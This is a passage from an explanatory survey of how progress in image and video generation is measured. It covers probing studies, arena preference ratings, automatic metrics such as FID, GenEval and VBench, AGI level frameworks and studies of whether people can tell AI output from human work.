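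*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) applies this method to simulated scenes with moving, falling and colliding objects, where the simulator supplies the true values. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) describes a related experiment by Kneifl and colleagues. A probe on a video transformer's activations could distinguish physically plausible videos from implausible ones, but a probe on the compressed video that enters the transformer did no better than chance. The transformer must therefore have made the difference easier to detect. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) mentions similar signs in the open model CogVideoX.

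However, a probe shows what researchers can read from a model, which may differ from what the model uses. A model could represent an object's speed but ignore it when drawing the next position. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* tests for this by changing the activations. Pushing them along the line the probe found for the direction in which an object rolls could change the motion in the generated video. This is stronger evidence than successful prediction that the model uses the information, but it doesn't show that the model applies a physical law.

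These results also bear on LeCun's objection that predicting pixels is a poor way to learn about the world. Consistent with his argument, Garrido and colleagues had found that models trained to predict hidden parts of a video in a learned, more abstract form distinguished physically impossible events from possible ones, while models that predict pixels stayed closer to chance. But the probing studies suggest that video generators may hold physical information that their output doesn't reveal.

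### Performance and competence

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language (competence) from their use of it (performance). Someone who loses track halfway through a long sentence still knows the grammar. Similarly, a video model might have an ability that a particular test does not reveal.

Zeller and colleagues found that Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did much worse than people on pictures of Rush Hour puzzles, but about as well as people when they received the position, size and angle of every car as text. The models could plan the moves but had difficulty working with the picture. Correct pictures of the intermediate steps helped Google's image-generating models with some of the other puzzles. On several, though, these models still did no better than the corresponding text-only model or even chance, so drawing errors were only part of the problem.

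Researchers disagree about what holds video models back. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026) argues that the models can draw well enough but cannot turn a written prompt into clear rules and a goal. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* emphasizes control. Before training, Wan 2.2 often altered the background or the objects, which ruined the solution regardless of how well the model had reasoned. After training, its score on unfamiliar tasks rose from 0.329 to 0.610. The increase could mean that training mainly taught the model to leave the scene alone, which removed an obstacle to performance, or that it taught the model general reasoning skills.

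Video and language models should be judged by the same standard when deciding which stage of language-model development video has reached. Chain-of-thought prompts roughly tripled PaLM's arithmetic score without changing its weights, so the model was more capable than its first score suggested. Video would look more advanced than it is if a model's best result from many prompts, attempts and restarts were compared with a language model's first answer, and less advanced if its first attempt were compared with the output of a carefully prompted language model.

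Researchers can always blame a model's failure on the test, so a claim of hidden competence is more convincing when they identify the obstacle, remove it and see the score rise. Jun and colleagues did this for the length of the task. Their model could often finish a maze from a correct opening even though it failed from the start. But the checking program gave it real help by locating each mistake, so the results are good evidence that the model can handle short stretches and weaker evidence that it can plan a whole route.

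### Counterparts to chain-of-thought and o1

Without special training, video models can solve some puzzles from an instruction, but they fail most that need several steps. In this respect they resemble GPT-2, which could attempt many tasks but not reliably.

Comparing milestones in reasoning requires a closer match. Chain-of-thought became important because the same model solved more problems when it wrote out its working. Xu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with SenseNova-U1, which alternates pictures and text. It scored 0.638 on VBVR-Pro when trained with several intermediate pictures, and 0.527 with the pictures condensed into one. Replacing the text between the pictures with meaningless filler hardly changed the score, which was 0.629. For ThinkMorph, another model of this kind, condensing the pictures lowered the score only from 0.373 to 0.349.

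They also deleted the trained SenseNova-U1's intermediate output as it worked. Its score fell to 0.099 without the pictures and to 0.533 without the text. The first figure probably overstates how much the pictures matter, because the model had never trained on solutions without them. Together, the experiments show that visual steps can replace written ones in at least one model. That model produces finished pictures and feeds them back into itself, as a language model does with text, so the result does not necessarily apply to generators that denoise a whole clip at once.

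Researchers have also tried o1's training method on video. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a model rewarded for correctly solving mazes, FlowFree and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Its success rates rose by about three to six percentage points. Xu and colleagues raised the VBVR-Pro score of a small version of Wan 2.2 from 0.470 to 0.548, compared with 0.503 for ordinary training on the same problems. On tasks outside the training set, their training raised the score from 0.300 to 0.377.

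The method is broadly the same as o1's, but the gains are much smaller than those o1 made on the AIME mathematics competition. o1 also learned to write more on harder problems, while Xu and colleagues' model used 30 denoising steps for every puzzle. *ViDecide*'s frame-by-frame model is closer to o1 in this respect because it chooses when to stop.

Physical accuracy has no counterpart among the language milestones. Physics-IQ can show that one video model is better than another, but a given score doesn't correspond to anything in GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Probing video models doesn't help match them to the milestones either, because none of the milestones depended on what a probe could find inside a language model.

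The reasoning results also came in a different order than in language. In-context learning appeared with GPT-3, more than four years before o1 was trained to reason with reinforcement learning. In video, reinforcement learning on puzzles appeared in May 2026, six months before Hochlehnert and colleagues published their results on learning from examples. Tong and colleagues had seen a small benefit from examples in 2025, but Sora 2's prompt rewriter might account for it. The early arrival of reinforcement learning is poor evidence that video models had matured, because researchers could borrow the method as soon as it had worked for language.

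## Quality ratings by people and by automatic metrics

Puzzles and physics tests cover only part of what users want from a picture or a clip. Developers judge general quality by asking people which of two outputs they prefer, or by having a program score each output. Both methods produce numbers that look comparable to language model scores.

### Preference arenas and their arithmetic

The best-known site for such votes is Arena, which opened in 2023 and was later called LMArena. A user types a request, two unnamed models respond, and the user picks the better response. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a similar arena for images and video. When its image arena opened in 2024, the company supplied the prompts and visitors only chose between the results, according to *Image Generators in the Arena*.

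From the votes, both sites compute a preference rating for each model, often called an Elo score after the system used in chess. The ratings R predict how people will vote:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If model A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the votes. A 200-point lead corresponds to 76%, and a 400-point lead to 91%. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model to fit the ratings of all its models to all the votes at once, whereas chess ratings change after every game.

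The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 200 points to every video model on Arena would not change any lead or prediction. The scale needs a starting value, but the choice is arbitrary. Arena describes the conversion to chess-like numbers, which includes adding 1,000, as "purely cosmetic". *WorldJen* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) centred its ratings of six video models on 1,500. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, Seedance 1.5 pro has exactly 1,000 points and no margin of error, so the company apparently rates the other models relative to it.

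The same model can therefore have very different ratings. In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis gave Kling 3.0 Pro 1,093 points for videos with sound and 1,250 for videos without. In June, LLM Stats' *Best AI for Video Generation in 2026* (2026) put Kling v3 at 2,031.

These are the leaders on three of Arena's boards:

| Board | Date | Leader | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 22 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | 9.2 million |
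| Images, art prompts only | 29 November 2026 | GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 1,422 | 0.95 million |
| Video from text | 1 December 2026 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 1,541 | 0.98 million |

Ratings on the Arena (2026) video board and the Arena text board are not on a shared scale, even though Arena computes all its boards with the same software, as LMArena explained when it published the code. A shared scale would require linking the boards through common questions or test-takers. The formula gives Omni 1.2 a 52% chance of beating Gemini 4 Carbon, but no voter has compared a video clip with a chat answer, and it is unclear what they would be judging.

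For the same reason, a rating of about 1,300 means nothing by itself. The small language model Granite 4.1 8B has 1,305 points on the text board, and Wan 2.6 has 1,325 on the video board. These scores do not show that Wan 2.6 makes videos about as well as Granite writes.

### Comparing leads and rates of gain

Each of these models is about 220 points behind the leader on its own board, which means the leader should beat it about 78% of the time. The size of a lead depends on the conditions of the vote as well as on the models, so leads on different boards may not be comparable, even though subtracting one rating from another cancels out the starting value.

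The gap between two video models' ratings can depend on whether the videos have sound. On Artificial Analysis's board for videos with sound, HappyHorse-1.0 and Seedance 2.0 tied at 1,211 points. On the board for videos without sound, HappyHorse led Seedance by 84 points, which corresponds to winning about 62% of the votes between them.

A model's rating also depends on the choice of prompts. Suppose a new image model wins 75% of votes on prompts that ask for lettering and 50% on all others. If half of the prompts ask for lettering, it wins 62.5% overall and leads by 89 rating points. If only a tenth do, it wins 52.5% and leads by 17. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a real example, in which a new model gained 79 points over its predecessor overall but 91 on text rendering.

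Voters who disagree or choose carelessly make leads smaller. If careful voters would prefer model A to model B 80% of the time, A should lead by 241 points. If 30% of the votes are random, A's share drops to 71% and its lead to 156 points, though neither model has changed. In the study by Inbasekar and colleagues, seven people cast 2,696 votes on pairs of videos and agreed with one another only 66.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. Nobody has shown that people disagree about videos and text equally often, so 100 points may represent a larger difference in quality in one arena than in another.

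Rates of gain have the same weaknesses. LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025) listed the highest video rating as 1,383 on 12 December 2025. The highest rating rose to 1,457 in Arena's figures for 12 May 2026 and to 1,541 on 1 December. This gain of 158 points in a year means the new leader should beat the old one about 71% of the time.

Over that year, however, the voters changed. In December 2025, people voted on a Discord server, where anyone could judge clips that other users had requested. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), votes from the main website began to count in January, and since March only the person who wrote the prompt has been able to vote. OpenAI's best entry, presumably Sora 2 Pro on both dates, provides a rough check on the effect of these changes. Its score rose from 1,356 to 1,368 points over the year, while the leader's margin over it grew by 146 points,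 from 27 to 173. The change in voters therefore does not appear to explain most of the measured progress.

On the text board, progress looks much slower. Claude Opus 4.6, which joined in February 2026, still has 1,503 points, 24 fewer than Gemini 4 Carbon. Under the formula, that gap means the newer model should win 53% of the votes between them. Claude Fable 5.2 came out nine months after Opus 4.6 and costs more, but it scores one point lower.

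Arena's text board, which Arena describes as a ranking for everyday chat, captures only part of language models' improvement in 2026. When two models both answer an ordinary question well, voters have to choose on tone or layout, and the votes split almost evenly. People who want help with an email will rarely find out that Fable 5.2 can program a game level. Current video models still make visible mistakes, so a better one has more opportunities to win. The faster gain in video ratings may show that video is further from the point at which ordinary users stop noticing improvements, but it can't show which modality is advancing faster overall.

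The best overall rating in LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) was 1,264 on 16 December 2025, and the best rating on Arena's image board for art prompts was 1,422 in November 2026. The difference is 158 points, the same as the gain in video, but it is not a reliable measure of progress in image generation because the two ratings come from different sets of prompts. Arena also began to filter out vague prompts in February 2026.

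### FID and CLIPScore

Votes are slow to collect, so researchers have long relied on automatic metrics. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) reviewed 37 papers from computer vision conferences and found that 17 used only automatic metrics. Many of the others showed people fewer than 100 images per model. Scores such as FID and CLIPScore are therefore the main record of early progress in image generation.

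FID, short for Fréchet inception distance, compares a collection of generated images with a collection of real ones. Inception, a network trained to name the objects in photographs, turns each image into 2,048 numbers. A program then calculates the average m of these numbers in each collection and their covariance C, which describes how they vary together:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

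Tr means the sum of the numbers on the diagonal of a matrix. If there were only one number per image, the formula would reduce to (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where m is the average and s is the standard deviation. If the real images had an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated images had an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, the FID would be (5 − 6)² + (2 − 1)² = 2. A lower FID is better, and zero means that the averages and covariances match.

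FID ignores the prompt, so a model could get a good score while drawing the wrong things. Its scores can also differ from people's judgments of how good the pictures look. In 2023, Stability AI reported that its new model SDXL had a worse FID than earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, although people preferred its images. FID is also saturated on the usual test with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2024, an image model called VAR scored 1.73, slightly better than the 1.78 of real photographs held back for comparison. Below 1.78, a lower FID no longer shows that the images are more realistic.

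Fréchet video distance (FVD) applies the same idea to clips. Inbasekar and colleagues criticise it because clips can score well if their textures resemble real footage, even when their physics is impossible.

CLIPScore does take the prompt into account. It uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. CLIP turns the image and the prompt into two lists of numbers, and the score depends on the angle between them:

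CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(image, prompt), 0)

CLIPScore uses a single angle to measure how well a picture matches the whole prompt. CLIP is good at detecting that a picture contains a dog, a cat, something brown and something black, but much less reliable at distinguishing a brown dog and a black cat from a black dog and a brown cat. It also processes only the first 77 tokens of a prompt. No particular CLIPScore shows that a picture is correct, so it is hard to tell when the measure is saturated.

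More recent methods ask a language model that reads images whether the picture fits the prompt. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon et al., 2024) tested several of these methods on mistakes that image models actually make. The methods did not significantly outperform CLIPScore on the hardest mistakes.

### GenEval and benchmark drift

GenEval, released in 2023, checks specific facts about a picture. Its 553 prompts ask for one or two objects, a colour, a number from two to four, or a position such as "left of". An object detector finds the objects, CLIP identifies their colours, and a program compares the boxes around them to check their positions. Comparing boxes can fail on simple scenes. For example, a correct picture of a suitcase under a table may be marked wrong because the box around the table also covers the suitcase.

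When GenEval came out, its results matched human judgements on 83% of images. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked it again in *GenEval 2*, using 23,226 human judgements of eight models. The table shows six of these models, without prompt rewriting.

| Model | Correct according to GenEval | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
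| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| BAGEL | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

GenEval ranks BAGEL above Google's model, but people rank them the other way around. The gap of 17.7 percentage points for Google's model is large compared with the two- or three-point improvements that papers typically report on this test.

Kamath and colleagues call the growing gap benchmark drift. They attribute it to images looking less and less like those that the detector and CLIP can judge reliably. But part of the gap would appear even if the error rate stayed the same. Suppose a detector wrongly rejects 20% of correct pictures and wrongly accepts 20% of incorrect ones. A model that is right half the time would still score 50%, because the mistakes cancel out, but a model that is right 95% of the time would score only 77% (0.95 × 0.8 +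 0.05 × 0.2). A constant error rate cannot explain why BAGEL scores higher than Google's model on GenEval, so the detector's error rates must also differ between models.

With rewritten prompts, people judged 96.7% of the pictures from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image correct, while GenEval, an automatic test, marked 82.1% correct. GenEval must have rejected at least 15% of the correct pictures, so a model that made no mistakes but produced similar-looking images would score about 85%. GenEval was therefore saturated even though its scores still suggested room for improvement. With rewritten prompts, people judged at least 94.8% of the pictures correct for each of the four newest models, including FLUX.1-dev, which dates from August 2024.

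A later check in *EPIC* (2026), which describes a method for controlling image generators, gave a similar result. Of 227 pictures made with the method that GenEval had failed, GPT-5.5 judged 83.7% correct. The check covered only failed pictures, so it could not reveal incorrect ones that GenEval had passed.

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts that combine between three and ten elements, such as "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep". Each object, number, property or relation counts as one element, and a picture is correct only if all of its elements are correct. In the human evaluation, the best model, Qwen-Image with rewriting, got 85.3% of the elements right but 35.8% of the whole prompts.

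Most of this difference arises because the model must get every element of a prompt right. If a model gets each element right 85.3% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete 62% of three-element prompts and 20% of ten-element prompts. The average over all prompt lengths in the test is 38%, close to the actual result. The lower score on GenEval 2 reflects a stricter test and is not evidence that image models are less capable than GenEval suggested.

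Kamath and colleagues introduced Soft-TIFA, which scores pictures automatically. It puts one question about each element of the prompt to a language model that can read images, and records the probability the model gives to the right answer. Soft-TIFA scores the whole prompt with the geometric average of these probabilities, so that one missing element pulls the score down sharply. For example, probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10 have an ordinary average of 0.67 but a geometric average (the cube root of their product) of 0.45.

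Given one correct and one incorrect picture, Soft-TIFA scores the correct one higher about 94.5% of the time. It is less accurate as a measure of how often a model succeeds. It overrates Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which the old test underrated. The model scored 44.6 on whole prompts, but people judged its images correct for only 31.0% of them.

The judges can also become outdated. Kamath and colleagues tested three versions of Alibaba's Qwen-VL, released between August 2024 and September 2025, as judges. When asked one question about the whole prompt, each version agreed well with people about image models older than itself but less well about newer ones. The decline was smaller with Soft-TIFA, but they expect that greater changes in image models could affect it too. *DynEval* (2026) instead trains an evaluator to judge both image quality and fidelity to the prompt. This evaluator would also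 need to be checked against human ratings as new image models appear.

### VBench and newer video judges

VBench is a common automatic test for video generation, with sixteen measures and more than 900 prompts. Some measures use neural networks to turn each frame of a clip into a list of numbers, then compare the lists. Others estimate how smoothly things move, identify objects or classify actions.

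A video can score high for consistency and still be far from perfect, because the score measures how closely the frames resemble one another. A frozen picture would get full marks. Several of the networks also shrink each frame to 224 × 224 pixels, about 5% of the pixels in a 720p frame, so small errors disappear. A later version, VBench 2.0, has a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each video instead. According to Inbasekar and colleagues, this gives every video model a score near the maximum, and the scores are too close together to rank the models reliably.

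The measures of action and content have a different problem. *CodingVBench* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used VBench's prompts to compare generated videos with videos that language models had made by writing code. For the prompt "baby waking up", the coded video showed the baby waking and stretching but scored zero for action, while the generated video scored one even though the baby stayed asleep. VBench had apparently rewarded a realistic scene of the right kind, whether or not the action happened.

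Three people judged whether each of 360 videos fulfilled its prompt. VBench's verdicts matched theirs 71.6% of the time, less than the 88.6% achievable by accepting every video. This comparison is somewhat harsh on VBench, because it had accepted only one of the two original videos for half of the chosen prompts. Even so, VBench accepted 75% of the generated videos that people considered failures.

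VBench also penalised simple drawings. People judged about 96% of the videos from both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to be complete, but VBench accepted 87.5% of Astra's and 59.2% of Opus's, which more often used plain geometric shapes. Anyone using VBench to compare the two models would have mistaken a difference in style for a difference in ability.

Language models that read images did better as judges. When given eight frames from each video, GPT-6.1 Sol matched people's judgments 92.7% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched them 93.9% of the time. Zhu and colleagues also edited the code of successful videos, for example by making an arrow miss its target. GPT-6.1 Sol scored the original higher than the edited version in all 50 pairs. But it accepted 37.5% of the generated videos that people had marked as failures, and Sonnet accepted 43.8%.

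Language models tend to answer "yes" when asked whether a video's physics is correct, so asking them for more detail may help. Inbasekar and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash answer ten questions about each aspect of quality on a scale from one to five. The resulting ratings ranked six video models in the same order as the human votes did. A random order would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching, but the models fell into three clearly separated groups, which made the task easier.

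### Tests with a right answer

Many language benchmarks avoid these difficulties because a program can check the answer. If the answer to an arithmetic problem is 42, it is correct whether the model dates from 2020 or 2026, and whatever style it writes in. GPT-3's accuracy on general-knowledge questions therefore still has a clear meaning. When models saturate such a test, their scores approach 100%, whereas GenEval's scoring errors kept the best image models well below that.

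Some of these tests contain wrong answers, and models may have seen the questions during training. The tests also cover only part of what language models do. Open-ended writing, such as a wedding speech, has no single correct answer, so evaluators need votes or judges, as they do for pictures. Some image tasks, such as solving mazes and outlining objects, do have right answers, but few people use image generators for them. Language models have a longer record of checkable scores partly because much of their work consists of questions with short answers. This makes their progress easier to measure, but it does not by itself show that image and video generation are less mature.

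### Is there a standard benchmark?

How mature image generation appears depends heavily on the test. Human raters judged Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the first Nano Banana, correct on 96.7% of GenEval's prompts and 32.3% of GenEval 2's, with prompt rewriting in both cases. On *GenOlympiad* (2026), a test designed to find the limits of leading models, it scored 5.5 under strict marking.

The newer Nano Banana Pro did best among the commercial models on GenOlympiad, with a strict score of 23.9. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators gave the same model an average of 8.63 out of ten. The two scores could support opposite conclusions about how mature image generation is. Scores on GenOlympiad can also depend heavily on how the prompts are written. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0.

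In 2025, the research group Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. When a language model's developer had not published enough information, Epoch could often estimate the training compute from benchmark scores. It could not do this for images and video because there were "no standardized benchmarks for frontier image and video models". Instead, it relied on users' preferences and what it knew about each company's computing resources.

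The remark still holds in late 2026. Researchers have since released many new tests, but these tests use different prompts, judges and scoring rules. A full run of VBench also requires 6,230 videos. That would cost about $4,400 with Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, at the median price of $0.70 a video that Arena lists, and almost $20,000 with Veo 3.1, at $3.20 a video.

The arenas come closest to a standard, since Arena's video board ranks 51 models in one place. But each board covers a single modality, and its voters and prompts change over time. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (October 2026) used Artificial Analysis's published preference ratings for eleven image models and VBench's published quality score for seven video models. It left out the LTX family of video models for lack of a matching public score, although Artificial Analysis's video board listed several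 versions of it.

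## Scales that compare AI with human ability

Tests of text, images and video lack a common reference. Human performance could provide one, since the same adult can write an essay, draw a dog and film a street. However, the meaning of "better than 90% of adults" depends on which adults take part, what tools they use and whether people do the task at all.

### Levels of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) divided the path to AGI into levels of performance, called "Levels of AGI". They rated narrow systems, which do a clearly defined set of tasks, separately from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills.

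| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri; leading language models, for short essays and simple code | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL·E 2, Imagen, Grammarly | None |
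| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

The table puts image generation two levels ahead of ChatGPT in September 2023, when Morris and colleagues made these estimates, but the two ratings cover different ranges of tasks. DALL·E 2 was rated on one kind of task, while a general rating depends on the level a system reaches on most cognitive tasks. Weakness in mathematics and factual accuracy lowered ChatGPT's rating. For short essays alone, the leading language models were Competent, one level below DALL·E 2's rating for image generation.

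Even that gap depends on who the skilled adults are. The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill, so a rating for English writing, for example, compares a system with adults who are literate and fluent in English. By the same rule, DALL·E 2 should have been compared with people who can draw. Yet Morris and colleagues rated it Expert because its images were better than "most people are able to draw", and most people have never learned to draw well. The rating was their own estimate, as they had no test results comparing people with image models.

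A model's rating can depend heavily on which people it is compared with. Suppose that, out of every hundred adults, five can make better pictures than a certain model. Compared with all adults, the model is at the 95th percentile and rates as Expert. If ten of the hundred draw regularly, including those five, the model beats only half of the people who draw and rates as Competent. If two of the five are the only professional illustrators, the model beats no professionals. The choice matters less for writing, because in many countries almost every adult can write. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects more broadly that "human" is not a well-defined comparison group, since people differ in education, culture and access to tools.

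The skill being compared is hard to define for video. Anyone with a phone can film a realistic ten-second clip of a street, but a ten-second shot of a dragon landing on that street normally takes a team of specialists. The same generator could therefore rank near the bottom of a human-ability scale for the first clip and near the top for the second.

A single percentile also combines skills that people and models have to different degrees. Even the best image model in the tests by Kamath and colleagues usually got at least one detail of a prompt wrong. Most adults could draw three pigs and a sheep, though few could make them look real. Compared with people, the model might rank near the top for realism but near the bottom for counting.

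Morris and colleagues kept DALL·E 2 below level 4 because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible lettering. Newer models produce much better lettering, but they would have to be compared with illustrators before being placed at level 4. Morris and colleagues also thought DALL·E 2 might be only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best images. Tools that rewrite prompts have since made this less of a problem.

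### How researchers have revised the levels

Level 4 was first called "Virtuoso" and later renamed. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that the scheme treats generality as all or nothing, and proposed five levels of generality based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. These levels would help distinguish between image models. Nano Banana Pro can outline objects and estimate depth as well as make pictures, so it is more general than DALL·E 2, but the original table would probably class both as narrow.

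In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a more thorough follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It proposes giving each system a profile across ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. The score for each faculty would be the percentage of people the system outperforms in a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

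However, their framework has no place for image generation. Its "generation" faculty covers text, sound, actions and internal thoughts. Burnell and colleagues describe native image generation as an ability "not found in humans" and mention it alongside lidar, which measures distances with laser light. They acknowledge that people produce text only indirectly, by moving their hands to write or type. People draw in much the same way, yet under this framework a language model could get a percentile for its writing, while an image model could not get one for its pictures.

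Burnell and colleagues recommend testing whole systems, including their built-in tools, and giving the human participants the same tools. The comparison is fair when the tool is a calculator or a search engine. But some chatbots make pictures by calling a separate image model. If the participants could use that model too, the test would mainly compare how well people and chatbots write prompts.

The framework is still a plan for measurement. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with hypothetical systems because good tests do not yet exist for several faculties. Google launched a public competition to build the missing tests when Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*.

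### The OECD's nine scales

In June 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, released its AI Capability Indicators, which describe stages in the development of each ability instead of percentiles. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists developed the scales, using expert judgement where suitable tests did not exist.

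The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates the best systems of November 2024 at 3 for language, vision, creativity, and knowledge, learning and memory. It rates them at 2 for social interaction, problem solving, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), manipulation of objects and robotic intelligence.

The OECD rates AI at level 3 for both language and vision, but its vision scale covers perception, and image generation has no scale of its own. The matching ratings therefore do not show that AI handles text and images equally well. The OECD based the vision rating on a sample of 120 computer vision applications and on 32 component skills, such as locating objects and analysing motion. Typical level 3 tasks include recognising faces and navigating a self-driving car.

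Pictures appear among the examples for other scales. On the creativity scale, drawing an object by modifying a set of examples is a level 1 task, painting a current head of state in the style of the Dutch masters is level 2, and creating an installation that combines visual art, music and interactive elements is level 3. On the knowledge scale, creating illustrations is a level 3 task, along with writing stories and programming. The same portrait could therefore be evidence for level 2 on the creativity scale and level 3 on the knowledge scale.

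The creativity rating also leaves unclear how image generators compare with language models. The overview places language models at level 2 and gives AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and other board games, as its example of a level 3 system. According to the full description of the scale, recent diffusion models have produced surprising results, which is the mark of level 3, but most generative systems struggle to produce anything surprising.

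The same level can also mean different things on different scales. AI overcomes hallucination, a language model's tendency to present false information as fact, at level 5 of the OECD's knowledge scale. Critical thinking, which would help a model avoid hallucination, appears at level 5 on the language scale, but the critical evaluation of knowledge appears at level 3 on the metacognition scale. Solving hallucination could therefore meet a requirement for level 3 on one scale and level 5 on another. The OECD acknowledges the inconsistency and says that future versions may need to remove it. It also acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

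Ratings match partly because of how the experts built the scales. They put the steps that AI had already taken at the lower levels and the remaining steps at the upper levels, so every current rating is a 2 or a 3. Four of the nine scales are rated 3 and five are rated 2, so 16 of the 36 possible pairs have the same rating. A match between two scales is therefore weak evidence that AI is equally advanced in both abilities.

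The OECD planned its first update for early 2026. In May, it published a measure, calculated from the nine indicators, of how close current AI comes to meeting the demands of different occupations (OECD, 2026). By this measure, AI comes closest in routine information processing and administrative work. In June, the project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, included this measure but no revised ratings. The November 2024 ratings predate Veo 3, Sora 2 and most reasoning models.

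### A profile based on human intelligence tests

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their scale is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived by analysing which mental abilities tend to go together in people's test results. It covers ten broad abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each worth up to ten points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57.

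Unlike the OECD, Hendrycks and colleagues include image generation. They divide visual processing into perception (four points), generation (three), reasoning (two) and the speed of visual search (one). For generation, a system earns one point each for making simple natural images, complicated images and simple natural videos. The simple prompts include a golden retriever in a park and somebody typing on a keyboard. The complicated ones include a horse with eight legs, and Abraham Lincoln touching his toes while George Washington does chin-ups.

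GPT-4 scored zero for generation and GPT-5 scored two, presumably because it could make images but not video. The best systems of late 2026 would probably score three, since they can easily make a short clip of somebody typing. Three is the maximum, so longer clips, more accurate physics or better control would not raise the score.

The total is also a poor way to compare modalities. A model that made flawless pictures and videos but did nothing else would earn three points. GPT-4 earned six for reading and writing and 21 for other abilities. The difference would reflect how many kinds of task each model can do and how many points the designers assigned to them. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to emphasise breadth, and they recommend reporting the whole profile because a total can hide a serious weakness, such as GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories.

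The points for generation depend little on comparison with human ability. Hendrycks and colleagues note that people can imagine simple pictures but often need tools to show a complicated one to others, so they treat AI's pictures as a sign of its capacity for imagination and "not as a direct analogue of human ability". The framework does compare AI directly with people in a drawing task, which involves connecting dots with four straight lines to make as many different designs as possible in a minute. A system earns the point for this kind of drawing if it does at least as well as a typical well-educated adult. But the task measures how quickly someone produces ideas, so being able to generate photorealistic images gives a system no advantage.

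### Can people tell AI work from human work?

Detection tests don't require choosing a percentile or a level. In the original version, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen ran this test with 284 people in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then had to pick the person.

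Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a shy young internet user, but only 36% of the time without those instructions. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time. With the instructions, judges correctly identified the real person only 27% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they must have noticed a difference and misread it. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) mentions a similar effect with pictures, in which people judged some AI faces, especially white ones, to be human more often than real faces.

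Results for still images vary widely. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people classified pictures as real or AI-generated, 20 at a time. They were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, and took an average of 7.3 seconds per picture. But Pavão chose difficult cases, using carefully selected images from the generator Midjourney. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which draws on a sample of 1,667, people were right about 85% of the time. The generators in that study included Imagen 3 and the one in GPT-4o, both well behind the image models of late 2026.

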